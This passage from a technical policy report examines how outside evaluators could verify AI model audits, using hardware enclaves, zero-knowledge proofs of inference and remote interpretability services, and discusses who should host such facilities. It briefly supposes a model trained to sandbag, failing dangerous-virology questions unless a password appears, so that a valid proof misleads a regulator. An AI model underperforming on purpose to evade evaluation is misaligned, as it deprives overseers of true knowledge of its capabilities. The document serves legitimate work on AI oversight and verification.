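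Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods may make flexHEGs unnecessary between states that trust each other enough. A British institute testing an American company's model is probably in that position. It could ask for a listed processor in a cabinet that both sides have sealed. This arrangement requires no new chips.

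## Attestable Audits and zero-knowledge proofs: showing others what was tested

A cabinet sealed by both the developer and the evaluator may satisfy the two of them, but a customer or foreign regulator who wasn't there still has to take their word for the result. *Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge, would publish signed reports from hardware enclaves so that outsiders could check the result. Zero-knowledge proofs serve the same purpose but rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip.

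### From the audit to the customer's answer

The Cambridge protocol has three steps, each in a fresh enclave:

1. *Prepare.* The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave, which makes a smaller copy by rounding the weights. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the copy. Developers can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave that will run the audit.
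2. *Audit.* The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions. The evaluator loads both into an enclave, and the developer loads the model. The enclave runs the test and produces a single aggregate score. It then signs a statement tying the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and sends the statement to a public registry.
3. *Use.* The developer serves the model to customers from another enclave, which fetches the registry entries and refuses to run if the model's fingerprint doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

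In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators had to trust Google that they were testing the model its customers use. The last step of the Cambridge protocol lets customers check for themselves that they are using the audited model. The team suggests that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the audited model. A user who receives a harmful answer could also take the signed answer to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

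A registry might also discourage developers from testing many private variants and advertising the best score, because the failed attempts would be on record. Readers could connect those attempts only if each entry named the developer. These benefits require the developer to serve every customer from an enclave.

### What the prototype cost

The team built the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the team ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processor cores, with the weights rounded to four bits. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (which tests for toxic replies). For comparison, it also ran the same four-bit model outside an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

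| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as GPU inference and was 110 times slower. Most of this difference comes from not using a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only 10%, although it doubled the price because Amazon's system required a larger machine. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference compares the GPU with four cores outside an enclave.

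The team expected that a version with GPU enclaves might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. That now looks pessimistic, since Tinfoil later measured a 6.7% slowdown in ordinary serving of a much larger model.

The rounding is a bigger problem than the speed. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the copy in the enclave, a difference the team attributes to precision and context size. If a developer audits the rounded copy and sells the original, the registry contains a score for a weaker model. The statement from the first step proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In a test for dangerous abilities, the copy could fail at something the original can do.

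Readers of the registry also have to trust the enclave's maker. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also ran the cloud. Anyone with a stolen signing key, like those extracted in the TEE.fail attack, could publish a false score. The team proposes repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also gives thieves more targets, because they need to break only one enclave to steal the weights or the questions.

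### Proving a score without an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. For an evaluation, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, like those in Harack and colleagues' proposals. It then runs the test and proves that it knows weights $W$ for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(W)=c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{grade}\big(F(W,x_i)\big)=s .$$

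Here $c$ is the published commitment, $F(W,x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $x_i$, and $s$ is the claimed score on $n$ questions. If the developer swaps in different weights or changes an answer, it has only a negligible probability of producing a valid proof.

It may seem that nobody could check such a claim without repeating the computation. But most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that $C=AB$. A checker can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

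$$A(Br)=Cr .$$

For tables with 6,144 rows and columns, this takes about 113 million multiplications instead of 232 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about two billion and draws its random numbers from larger sets to push that probability far below $1/p$.

Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this test. The checker sees commitments to the tables and a few numbers calculated from them. A zero-knowledge system masks these numbers so that they don't reveal the weights. The developer derives the random choices from a hash of its earlier commitments, so it can't pick convenient ones. This also lets a stranger check the proof years later without contacting the developer.

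South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmark scores and tests for bias. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover. The researchers used models ranging from simple regressions to medium-sized transformers, the type of network behind language models. They either bundled the proofs of individual answers or made one larger proof that covered them all. They also proposed that developers "predict, then prove", answering at once and producing a proof only when a user challenges the answer. In 2025, *Attestable Audits* described their method as orders of magnitude slower than its own.

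### The largest model so far

Proofs for language models took minutes or hours until recently. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and that a 2025 compiler needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also repeats an estimate of about 18 days for zkLLM to prove a 2,000-token reply. That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes a separate pass for every token, while a single pass over the finished reply can check them all.

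*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for DeepSeek-V3, a large model, but its benchmarks cover only selected components.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The table gives the developers' own measurements, taken on different hardware.

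| System | Model | Proving time | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 compiler | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,646 s for one token | 2,646 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 51 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9.3 s for 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s |

The VerInf time is Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's 9.3 seconds is an average per request. FlashProve proves requests in batches of 24, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

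According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread.

At these rates, proving a test of 1,000 questions that each filled 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about two hours and 35 minutes. The proofs would take up 19 GB. A third party could check them all in less than six hours on one thread, or in about 15 minutes by checking 24 at a time, if the machine had enough memory. Almost any regulator could afford this, and so could many journalists.

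Systems that disclose part of the computation can be simpler or faster. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check in which the server commits to its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each spot-check proof also discloses the weights along the path, which take up about 1.7 MB with their supporting data, so an enclave that limited exports to 1 MB a day couldn't release one.

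### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of text, which rules out tests where a model works through a long task with tools. By default, it proves only the token that follows the text, which is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. Users can instead check every token of a reply, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to the speed. However, the check on each token is looser because it lets the reply depart from the model's first choice.

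The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model. Proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. FlashProve and Sable therefore both convert the model to whole numbers. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model, and none matched that model's first choice at every token.

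This is less surprising given Anthropic's finding, cited by Solberg, that the first choices of the whole-number model and a 16-bit version differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a proof covers a substitute for the model that customers use. If an evaluator tests the whole-number version, the proof will be sound, but that version may score differently from the commercial one. The rounded copy in *Attestable Audits* has the same problem. A developer could avoid it by serving customers the whole-number model, if it accepted the loss in quality. Solberg measured that loss on two Qwen3 models, whose MMLU scores stayed within 1.6 points of those of the 16-bit versions.

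Song instead proposes checking random samples of the original floating-point computation, with a tolerance for rounding. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect more than half of it. The proposal is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. One test took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

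FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

The software also needs checking. Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. It also wrote a slow reference checker and proved it correct in Lean. The faster checker that people would normally use hasn't been proved correct, although it gave the same results as the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and working code all describe the same system.

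### Linking the proof to what customers receive

FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out proof of which model version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. With FlashProve, a developer could publish one commitment to a model's weights, prove the model's audit score against that commitment, and attach proofs to the model's replies to customers. Anyone could then see that the same weights produced the score and the replies.

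Doing this for every reply would take a lot of computation. Anthropic found that it took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as standard software needs to process the same text as a prompt. Generating text takes longer than reading it, so the multiple would be smaller for a service that writes long replies, but it would still be far above the overhead of an enclave.

The "predict, then prove" approach offers a cheaper option. If a developer proved one reply in every thousand, the extra GPU time would be 7 to 9% of the time needed to process the text. Suppose it secretly used other weights for a fraction $f$ of its replies, and an outsider picked $k$ of them at random to challenge. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be

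$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

With $f=1\%$ and $k=300$, that comes to 95%. The developer must not know in advance which replies the outsider will pick. It must also have served the whole-number model from the start, or honest replies would fail too. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that a customer may already have acted on a false reply, because the proofs arrive after the replies.

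### Hiding the questions without an enclave

With FlashProve, the developer has to see the evaluator's questions to answer them and make the proof. Two other cryptographic techniques can hide both sides' secrets.

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares held by different servers. A weight of 7 might become 105 on one server and −98 on another, and neither share alone reveals the 7. The servers can add two secret numbers by each adding their own shares. To multiply $a=a_1+a_2$ by $b=b_1+b_2$, they also need $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$, which neither can calculate alone, so they have to exchange messages. Engineers can group the messages for large multiplications, but a transformer also has steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, that take several rounds of communication in every layer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference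 of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead for language models as still significant and attributes much of it to communication. The servers could also recover the secret numbers by pooling their shares, so somebody has to make sure they don't collude.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The evaluator encrypts her questions and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only she can read. Most suitable schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the developer has to approximate every other operation with long sums and products. Each multiplication also adds noise, which the server has to remove periodically in a slow refreshing step before it corrupts the answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* calls this overhead significant too. Encryption alone also doesn't show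 the evaluator which weights the developer used. For that, she would need a proof covering the encrypted computation, which is much larger than the unencrypted one.

### Enclave or proof

For a developer choosing between *Attestable Audits* and a zero-knowledge proof, the differences are these:

| | *Attestable Audits* | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What a third person must trust | The chipmaker, the enclave's software and whoever guards the machine | Cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof |
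| Size of model | 8 billion parameters in the prototype, though GPU enclaves have run about 744 billion | 400 billion, for up to 1,024 tokens |
| Evaluator's questions | Hidden from the developer | Visible to the developer |
| Interactive white-box research | Possible in an enclave, but the protocol releases only one score | Impractical |

Someone who breaks an enclave may get both the weights and the ability to forge results. A flaw in a zero-knowledge proof system could let a developer prove a false score, but the weights would never have left the developer's computers. Developers worried about theft therefore have good reason to prefer proofs, but an evaluator who wants to keep test questions secret needs an enclave.

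Neither design suits a researcher who wants to explore a model. In *Attestable Audits*, she could put a probe in the test code and have the enclave output the probe's accuracy. But she would have to agree on the code with the regulator first, and she would get back only a single number. An exploratory study may need hundreds of runs, each depending on the result of the last. She would do better in an enclave that lets her take out more of her results, using the signed registry only for the final one.

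A proof could also cover an outside researcher's probe, which adds almost no computation to running a model with billions of weights. However, the developer would run the probe and give her the score, so it would see what she was looking for. The proof would show that the score was genuine without giving her any access to the model. Fine-tuning would be harder to cover, because the developer would have to prove each training step as well as the final answers.

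### A valid proof of a poor test

Suppose a developer commits to a model's weights in January, and an evaluator asks the model 500 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses. The model gets 26% right, about the same as guessing among four options. The developer publishes a valid proof of this score, and a regulator concludes that the model has little knowledge of virology.

The conclusion could still be wrong. Someone may have trained the model to fail such questions unless the prompt contains a password, like the sandbagging models in the UK institute's contest. The questions may also have been too confusing for anyone to answer. The proof is valid in either case, because it establishes only that these weights scored 26% on these questions. If the questions are secret, the public can't judge their quality, and in *Attestable Audits* it has to rely on the regulator to do so.

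In March, the developer fine-tunes the model for biotechnology companies and starts selling the new version. January's proof is still valid for the old weights but doesn't cover the new ones. A customer who asks for a proof with the model's replies will notice that the commitment has changed, but the developer's own staff may be using a third version that the developer has never committed to. New hidden prompts can also change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same, so Song's scheme commits the provider to those prompts as well.

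A proof for one reply can't rule out other models running elsewhere. Ruling them out would require accounting for all the developer's computers, a much larger task that Harack and colleagues take on.

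## Whether researchers can work this way

Signed audits and proofs are poorly suited to exploratory research. Whether researchers could do it in an enclave depends on what they need to do with the model and how long they have to wait between attempts.

### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager, who helped write the 2025 analysis of mutual privacy, had looked into this earlier. Their 2023 paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted researchers' needs into five groups: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. They then read 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, mostly for about half an hour each.

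In 26 of the 37 papers from AI companies, the researchers studied only models that they or their employer had built. Academics did so in one of 18 papers and otherwise used open models, APIs or a mixture. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone.

Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that access could decide whether a project went ahead. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. One of them couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour had come straight from the training data or had arisen by itself. An enclave wouldn't help with that, because it lets researchers run the model but doesn't show how the developer made it.

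Researchers' needs differed a lot by field. People who test behaviour could mostly manage with sampling, preferably with fine-tuning as well. For interpretability, one researcher said "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Another thought that some methods could trace what a model was doing without showing anyone the numbers. Bucknall and Trager similarly say that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from, and can switch off part of a model without knowing the values she is replacing. White-box research in an enclave depends on enough methods working without the researcher seeing these values.

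Bucknall and Trager recommended a special API for researchers but excluded model internals from it, because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Only two of the 12 interviewees worked on interpretability, so the study is weakest on the field that needs the most access. The methods have also since matured enough that developers use probes and steering when they test their own leading models.

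Later work adds little about daily research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also draws on interviews, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires red teaming and risk assessment without setting minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. RUSI held workshops on secure access to closed models but didn't centre them on particular evaluation methods. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that the gap between what a developer's staff can do with a model and what outsiders can do may grow.

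### Approved code and exploration

In the 2024 trial, both sides approved finished code. That approach suits a benchmark much better than it suits interpretability research.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. When they raise the values of three neurons, which are single numbers inside one layer, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, which a reviewer could approve in minutes.

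But the model has about 459,000 such neurons, and somebody has to find the right three. A researcher might go about it like this:

1. She runs some true and false statements through the model and sees that the middle layers differ most.
2. She picks one of those layers and lists the 20 neurons that differ most.
3. She raises all 20, and the model produces gibberish.
4. She tries smaller groups until one of them turns "truth" into "lie".
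5. She drops neurons from that group one by one until only three are left.
6. She tries other prompts, finds that the effect disappears when the prompt is a question, and goes back to the first step with different statements.

Suppose this takes 40 runs, at ten minutes each including time to think. The table adds a wait for approval before every run and assumes eight-hour days. The 27 minutes come from the 2024 trial, and five days is the time ONS once advertised for clearing outputs. Twenty working days is the minimum Charnock and colleagues want for a whole evaluation.

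| Wait before each run | Time for 40 runs | Runs possible in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1 day | 960 |
| 27 minutes | 3 days | 259 |
| 1 working day | 41 days | 19 |
| 5 working days | 201 days | 3 |

Once she knows what effect she is looking for, she could save some rounds by submitting a program that tries every neuron in a layer and reports the strongest effects. Long waits would probably also change what she tries, since someone with only three runs will use them on safe ideas.

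*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, argues that reviewing all code in advance is unrealistic even for ordinary cloud services, because people still find serious flaws in software years after its release and many services change weekly. The paper proposes a permanent public record of all the code a service runs, so that auditors can trace any misbehaviour to whoever signed the code. A research facility could similarly log every command and review the log later, but this wouldn't undo a theft of the weights.

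A limit on what leaves the enclave applies while she works and doesn't require anyone to read her code. If each of the 40 runs showed her ten neuron numbers and the model's next word, the whole search would release about 1 KB. A chart of every neuron in one layer would take 29 KB, so even a cap of 1 MB a day would let her see 34 such charts daily. She could explore quite freely under that cap if software checked the formats and no person had to clear each chart.

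### Exploring open models from a distance

Researchers already work on the internals of models that run on somebody else's computers. Northeastern University developed a shared service for this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), using a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Users write experiments with NNsight, a free Python library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF and NNsight partly to meet the need Bucknall and Trager had described.

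An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads a skeleton of the model, which has all its parts but no weights.
2. She writes ordinary Python that refers to those parts, such as "set these three neurons to 10". NNsight doesn't run it yet. It records the operations, with the places where each one reads a value from the model or writes one back.
3. NNsight sends this record to NDIF as a text file.
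4. NDIF already has the model loaded. It runs the model and carries out her operations at the recorded places.
5. Her computer receives only the values she marked with the command `.save()`.

A researcher adds `remote=True` to one line of code to run an experiment on NDIF instead of locally. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NNsight can express any experiment that researchers could write with standard hooks, including gradients, changes to weights and training loops. That covers much of the "everything" that Bucknall and Trager's interviewee wanted but thought an API could not yet provide.

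NDIF is also fast enough for exploration. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, communication added roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. For models of three billion parameters or more, a standard experiment ran faster through NDIF than on the team's own computing node. NDIF was also much faster than Petals, an earlier system that sends a model's internal values to the researcher's computer, where she changes them and sends them back. NDIF makes the changes and calculates the summary on the server, which an enclave would have to do anyway for security.

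NDIF hosts versions of Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and can load others on request. The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says users need an American affiliation or collaborator. *The Fabric* suggests developing an experiment on a small model locally, then running it remotely on a large one. This resembles working with mock assets, except that a small model gives real results.

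Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, even after much better open ones had come out. They suspect this was partly because large models are costly and difficult to run. An enclave that gave researchers access to a closed model but no engineering help might therefore attract fewer of them than its builders expect. The paper thanks many early testers of a pilot service with the largest Llama model, but its experiments measure speed, not what those testers achieved.

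NDIF restricts its users. Their edits apply only to a copy of the shared model's parameters, so they can't permanently change the model. They can use only models whose providers have authorised them. They also send a list of operations instead of their own program, which lets many people safely share one loaded model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on large models hosted remotely, though each user needs a separate copy. So at least one developer has given its own staff a freer version of the remote access that outsiders would want.

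All of NDIF's models have open weights, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge. NDIF shows that the interface works, but it doesn't test the protection of weights, because anyone can legally download them. For a closed model, the skeleton would disclose the architecture. `.save()` would also need to be restricted, or a user might retrieve the weights or values from which she could work them out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could support the system while keeping their parameters secret, but no company has yet shown this in public.

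### Interactive work inside an enclave

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, try to combine an enclave with NDIF's way of working. An attestation can't cover commands that a researcher types after the enclave has started, so standard enclave software for cloud services doesn't allow them.

INTCC (interactive confidential computing) splits the enclave in two. The researcher types into a "controller", which nobody has to trust. The private data are in a "runtime", whose software the chip has measured. When she loads a table, the controller returns a stand-in that contains no data. If she asks for the table's average, the controller passes the request to the runtime, which does the calculation and returns another stand-in. She can use both stand-ins in further commands as if they were ordinary Python objects.

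The researcher sees an actual value only if its label allows it. Every item in the runtime has one of five labels, from raw private data to public, and a result takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. Only approved functions can make a label less restrictive, for instance by adding noise to a statistic. The runtime blocks all other ways for data to leave, including files and network connections.

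The runtime also logs each operation. At the end it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the logged operations followed the rules, so the data's owner can check this without learning what the researcher did. This would be useful to an evaluator who wanted to hide her method from a developer.

Bing and colleagues tested INTCC on a server with an AMD processor and one H100. They fine-tuned open models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. With 1,000 training examples, fine-tuning took about 4.5% longer than in an ordinary enclave. With 10,000 examples and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it took less than 1% longer. Three data-analysis tools were 6 to 17% slower. These figures don't include the slowdown from the enclave itself, because Bing and colleagues didn't compare INTCC with an unprotected machine.

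These figures are also for whole jobs, whereas someone exploring a model cares about the delay after each command. The proof alone took about nine seconds in each of the four workloads for which Bing and colleagues give a breakdown. That delay is fine at the end of a session but would be irritating after every command, and they concede that the proof is too heavy for interactive work.

In its developers' own security tests, INTCC blocked every attempt to print private data, save it to a file or send it over the network. It doesn't defend against hidden signals, such as deliberate variations in timing.

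INTCC protects the owner's data, but adapting it to protect model weights would take more than labeling the weights private. Everything calculated from them would then be private too, including the model's answers, so the developer would have to approve a function for releasing each kind of result, such as "show the ten most active neurons". INTCC's existing functions remove names from text and blur statistics about records, which would not protect weights. Even with approved functions, a dishonest researcher could alter the model so that the list of active neurons revealed a few of its weights, so the facility would still need to cap the total amount of output.

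Bing and colleagues report no test with users. The closest they come is an example in which a researcher chooses a maximum text length for training. She would see a blurred statistic of 1,556 tokens instead of the true 1,539, but either would lead her to choose 2,048. Blurred data might not be enough for someone looking for three neurons among thousands.

### Asking the people who would use it

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, the designer's own account of work on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops that are the only user research on enclaves for AI evaluation among these projects. It doesn't quote any participants. The prototypes included a page where the owners of the assets discussed each proposed computation in a chat and voted on it, and a simplified view of each computation's progress for people without technical training. These would make approval easier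 to follow, but a researcher exploring a model would still have to wait for the votes.

OpenMined's *Two Years In*, on its work with an American programme that gives researchers computing resources, reports that many people who could benefit from its tools have no deep background in privacy technology. Interpretability researchers using an enclave would probably have the same trouble, since they may know how to study a model but not how to read an attestation report.

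The projects that come closest to white-box research on a closed model each lack something.

| Project | Weights | What people did | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | Public | Ran approved code in an enclave | Some comments on usability |
| Gemini pilot | Secret | Sent prompts to an enclave | An account from AVERI |
| Pour Demain's test | Public | Read activations in an enclave | Timings only |
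| NDIF | Public | Explored internals without an enclave | Speed tests and informal feedback |
| INTCC | Public | Ran the designers' own jobs in an enclave | None |

None of these studies had outside researchers do open-ended work on closed weights in an enclave and then asked them how it went. The claim that researchers could work this way is therefore an inference from separate tests of its parts. It is plausible, mainly because of NDIF, but nobody knows how much the restrictions needed to protect secret weights would hinder their work.

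A proper study could hide a problem in a model, as in the UK institute's sandbagging contest, and have several teams look for it. Some teams would have the weights on their own machines, some would explore them in an enclave, and others would submit code for approval. The model would have to be open, since no developer would give secret weights to the first group. A smaller study could then use a closed model, where reviewers would have a real reason to refuse requests.

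The organisers could measure how often each group finds the problem, but if the enclave cut the success rate from 50% to 25%, they would need nearly 60 attempts per group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Each team would therefore have to work on several models. Waiting times are easier to compare because every command provides a measurement. The organisers should record how long each result took to appear and how much of that time was spent on computation, approval or checking at the exit.

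They should also ask researchers to record the ideas they dropped because of the rules, since these never appear in published papers. Another team could then try to confirm the findings using only the data the first team took out of the enclave. Someone should also attack the enclave under the same rules, since letting more data out is an easy way to please researchers.

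## Who should host and run the facility

Any such study needs a physical machine, and someone has to own it, guard it and decide who may use it. Without an enclave, that party has access to everyone's secrets, like the trusted third party that runs a test for both sides in *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarking.

An enclave hides secrets from its host, but the host can still unplug the machine or refuse entry to a researcher. The host may also receive a court order, and its staff are the people best placed to try a physical attack.

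### Five possible hosts

The table shows how each arrangement would normally work. Contracts can change most of it.

| Host | Who pays | Who can switch it off | Who has physical access | Who admits researchers | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer's country, and the machine's if different |
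| Commercial cloud | Whoever rents the machine | The cloud company and the renter | The cloud company's technicians | The renter, with the developer's consent | The countries of the cloud company and the data centre |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, or the minister above it | The institute's staff and contractors | The institute | The institute's country |
| Independent non-profit | Donors, or fees from both sides | The non-profit and its landlord | Usually the landlord's technicians | The non-profit | The countries of the non-profit and the data centre |
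| Evaluator | The evaluator or its funders | The evaluator | The evaluator's staff | The evaluator | The evaluator's country |

If the developer hosts the facility, the weights don't have to be moved, and nobody has to guard a new building or vet new administrators. But the developer then sets the terms of outside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators who get a model before its release rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead. Some companies also don't usually disclose whom they invite.

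A developer that can shut down the enclave could also stop a test it dislikes. The risk is smaller in a double-blind test, because the developer can't see the questions or the scores and so doesn't know which run is going badly. The risk is greater if the developer reviews what leaves the enclave, since it may then see early results while the evaluator is still working. A log kept by someone else would at least record the interruption.

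Commercial clouds have hosted most of the trials so far. Microsoft hosted the 2024 trial, Pour Demain used Tinfoil's platform, and Google DeepMind (2026) used Google's own cloud. Other developers' weights may already be in another company's data centre. Anthropic, for instance, sells access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and an evaluation there might expose the weights to few additional people.

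But these clouds aren't neutral. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. An evaluator could insist on a cloud company with no stake in the developer, but then the developer would have to move the weights, which it wanted to avoid.

The server is unlikely to be the main expense. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU per hour, running an eight-GPU server continuously costs about $210,000 a year. Staffing a single guard post around the clock takes about five people, who would probably cost more than that. Unlike a small facility with its own building, a cloud company can spread the cost of its guards over thousands of customers.

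A government institute can vet its staff thoroughly, and its budget doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. McCann-Sayles and Verma list the British and American institutes, along with the non-profit evaluator METR, among organisations that sometimes get more access than ordinary customers. But governments also have armies and intelligence services that might want a leading model for their own use. A developer would have to believe that the institute could refuse them, and a foreign developer would have less reason to. A new minister can also close the institute or change its purpose.

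A non-profit has no intelligence service and usually no competing product, but it needs funding. OpenMined has multi-year support for its evaluation infrastructure from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which makes it less dependent on developers but more dependent on one donor's priorities. Few non-profits own a data centre, so a non-profit host would usually rent space in one, and both sides would also have to trust the landlord. A non-profit seems better suited to admitting researchers and keeping the logs than to guarding the hardware.

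Hosting by the evaluator gives the evaluator's questions the most protection but leaves the developer's weights the least secure. Trask and colleagues list as a benefit of their method that developers don't have to transfer weights to an evaluator's infrastructure. A developer that worked with ten evaluators under this option would have to inspect ten buildings, and a thief would target the least secure one. The option makes sense for old or small models, or for an evaluator that already guards secrets of similar value.

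No host does well on every criterion, but one organisation can own the building while another admits the researchers and a third provides the funding.

### Pour Demain's plan for Europe

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three ways to deploy Pour Demain's architecture, which require different amounts of trust in different parties. The aim is to get as many developers as possible to take part. A company unwilling to send its weights to Brussels might accept an enclave in its own data centre, while one without suitable hardware might prefer to use someone else's.

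If developers can choose the arrangement, they will tend to pick the one that leaves them the most control, and those with something to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Two evaluations could then carry the same label even though, in one of them, the developer could shut the system off, controlled entry to the building and decided who was admitted. Each published result should therefore state who held these powers.

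*A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes a Europe-wide system in which accredited auditors would begin with voluntary pilots and move to mandatory audits once the pilots have shown that secure audits are feasible. It considers three kinds of site: facilities supported under the EU's Chips Act, the AI factories and larger "gigafactories" that the EU is promoting, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The blueprint also includes legal protection for developers' intellectual property, cost estimates and a list of EU funds that might pay for the system.

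The gigafactories won't be ready soon. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the call for tenders closes on 12 November 2026, the EU expects to choose the winners around the start of 2027, and each site should begin operating within 18 months of signing its contract. A site that signs in early 2027 would have until the second half of 2028 to open.

Gigafactories won't be public institutions either. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. The EU's share of that promise is worth at most 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure. In the table's terms, a gigafactory is a commercial cloud with a large public customer.

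That could still suit an audit programme. The EU will need to find uses for the computing time it has bought, and one audit server would take up very little of it. But the private operator would have physical access to the server. If the operator also trained its own models, it would be asking its competitors for their weights. EuroHPC's supercomputers are publicly owned, but they serve many researchers at once, so an audit facility there would need its own locked room and separate administrators.

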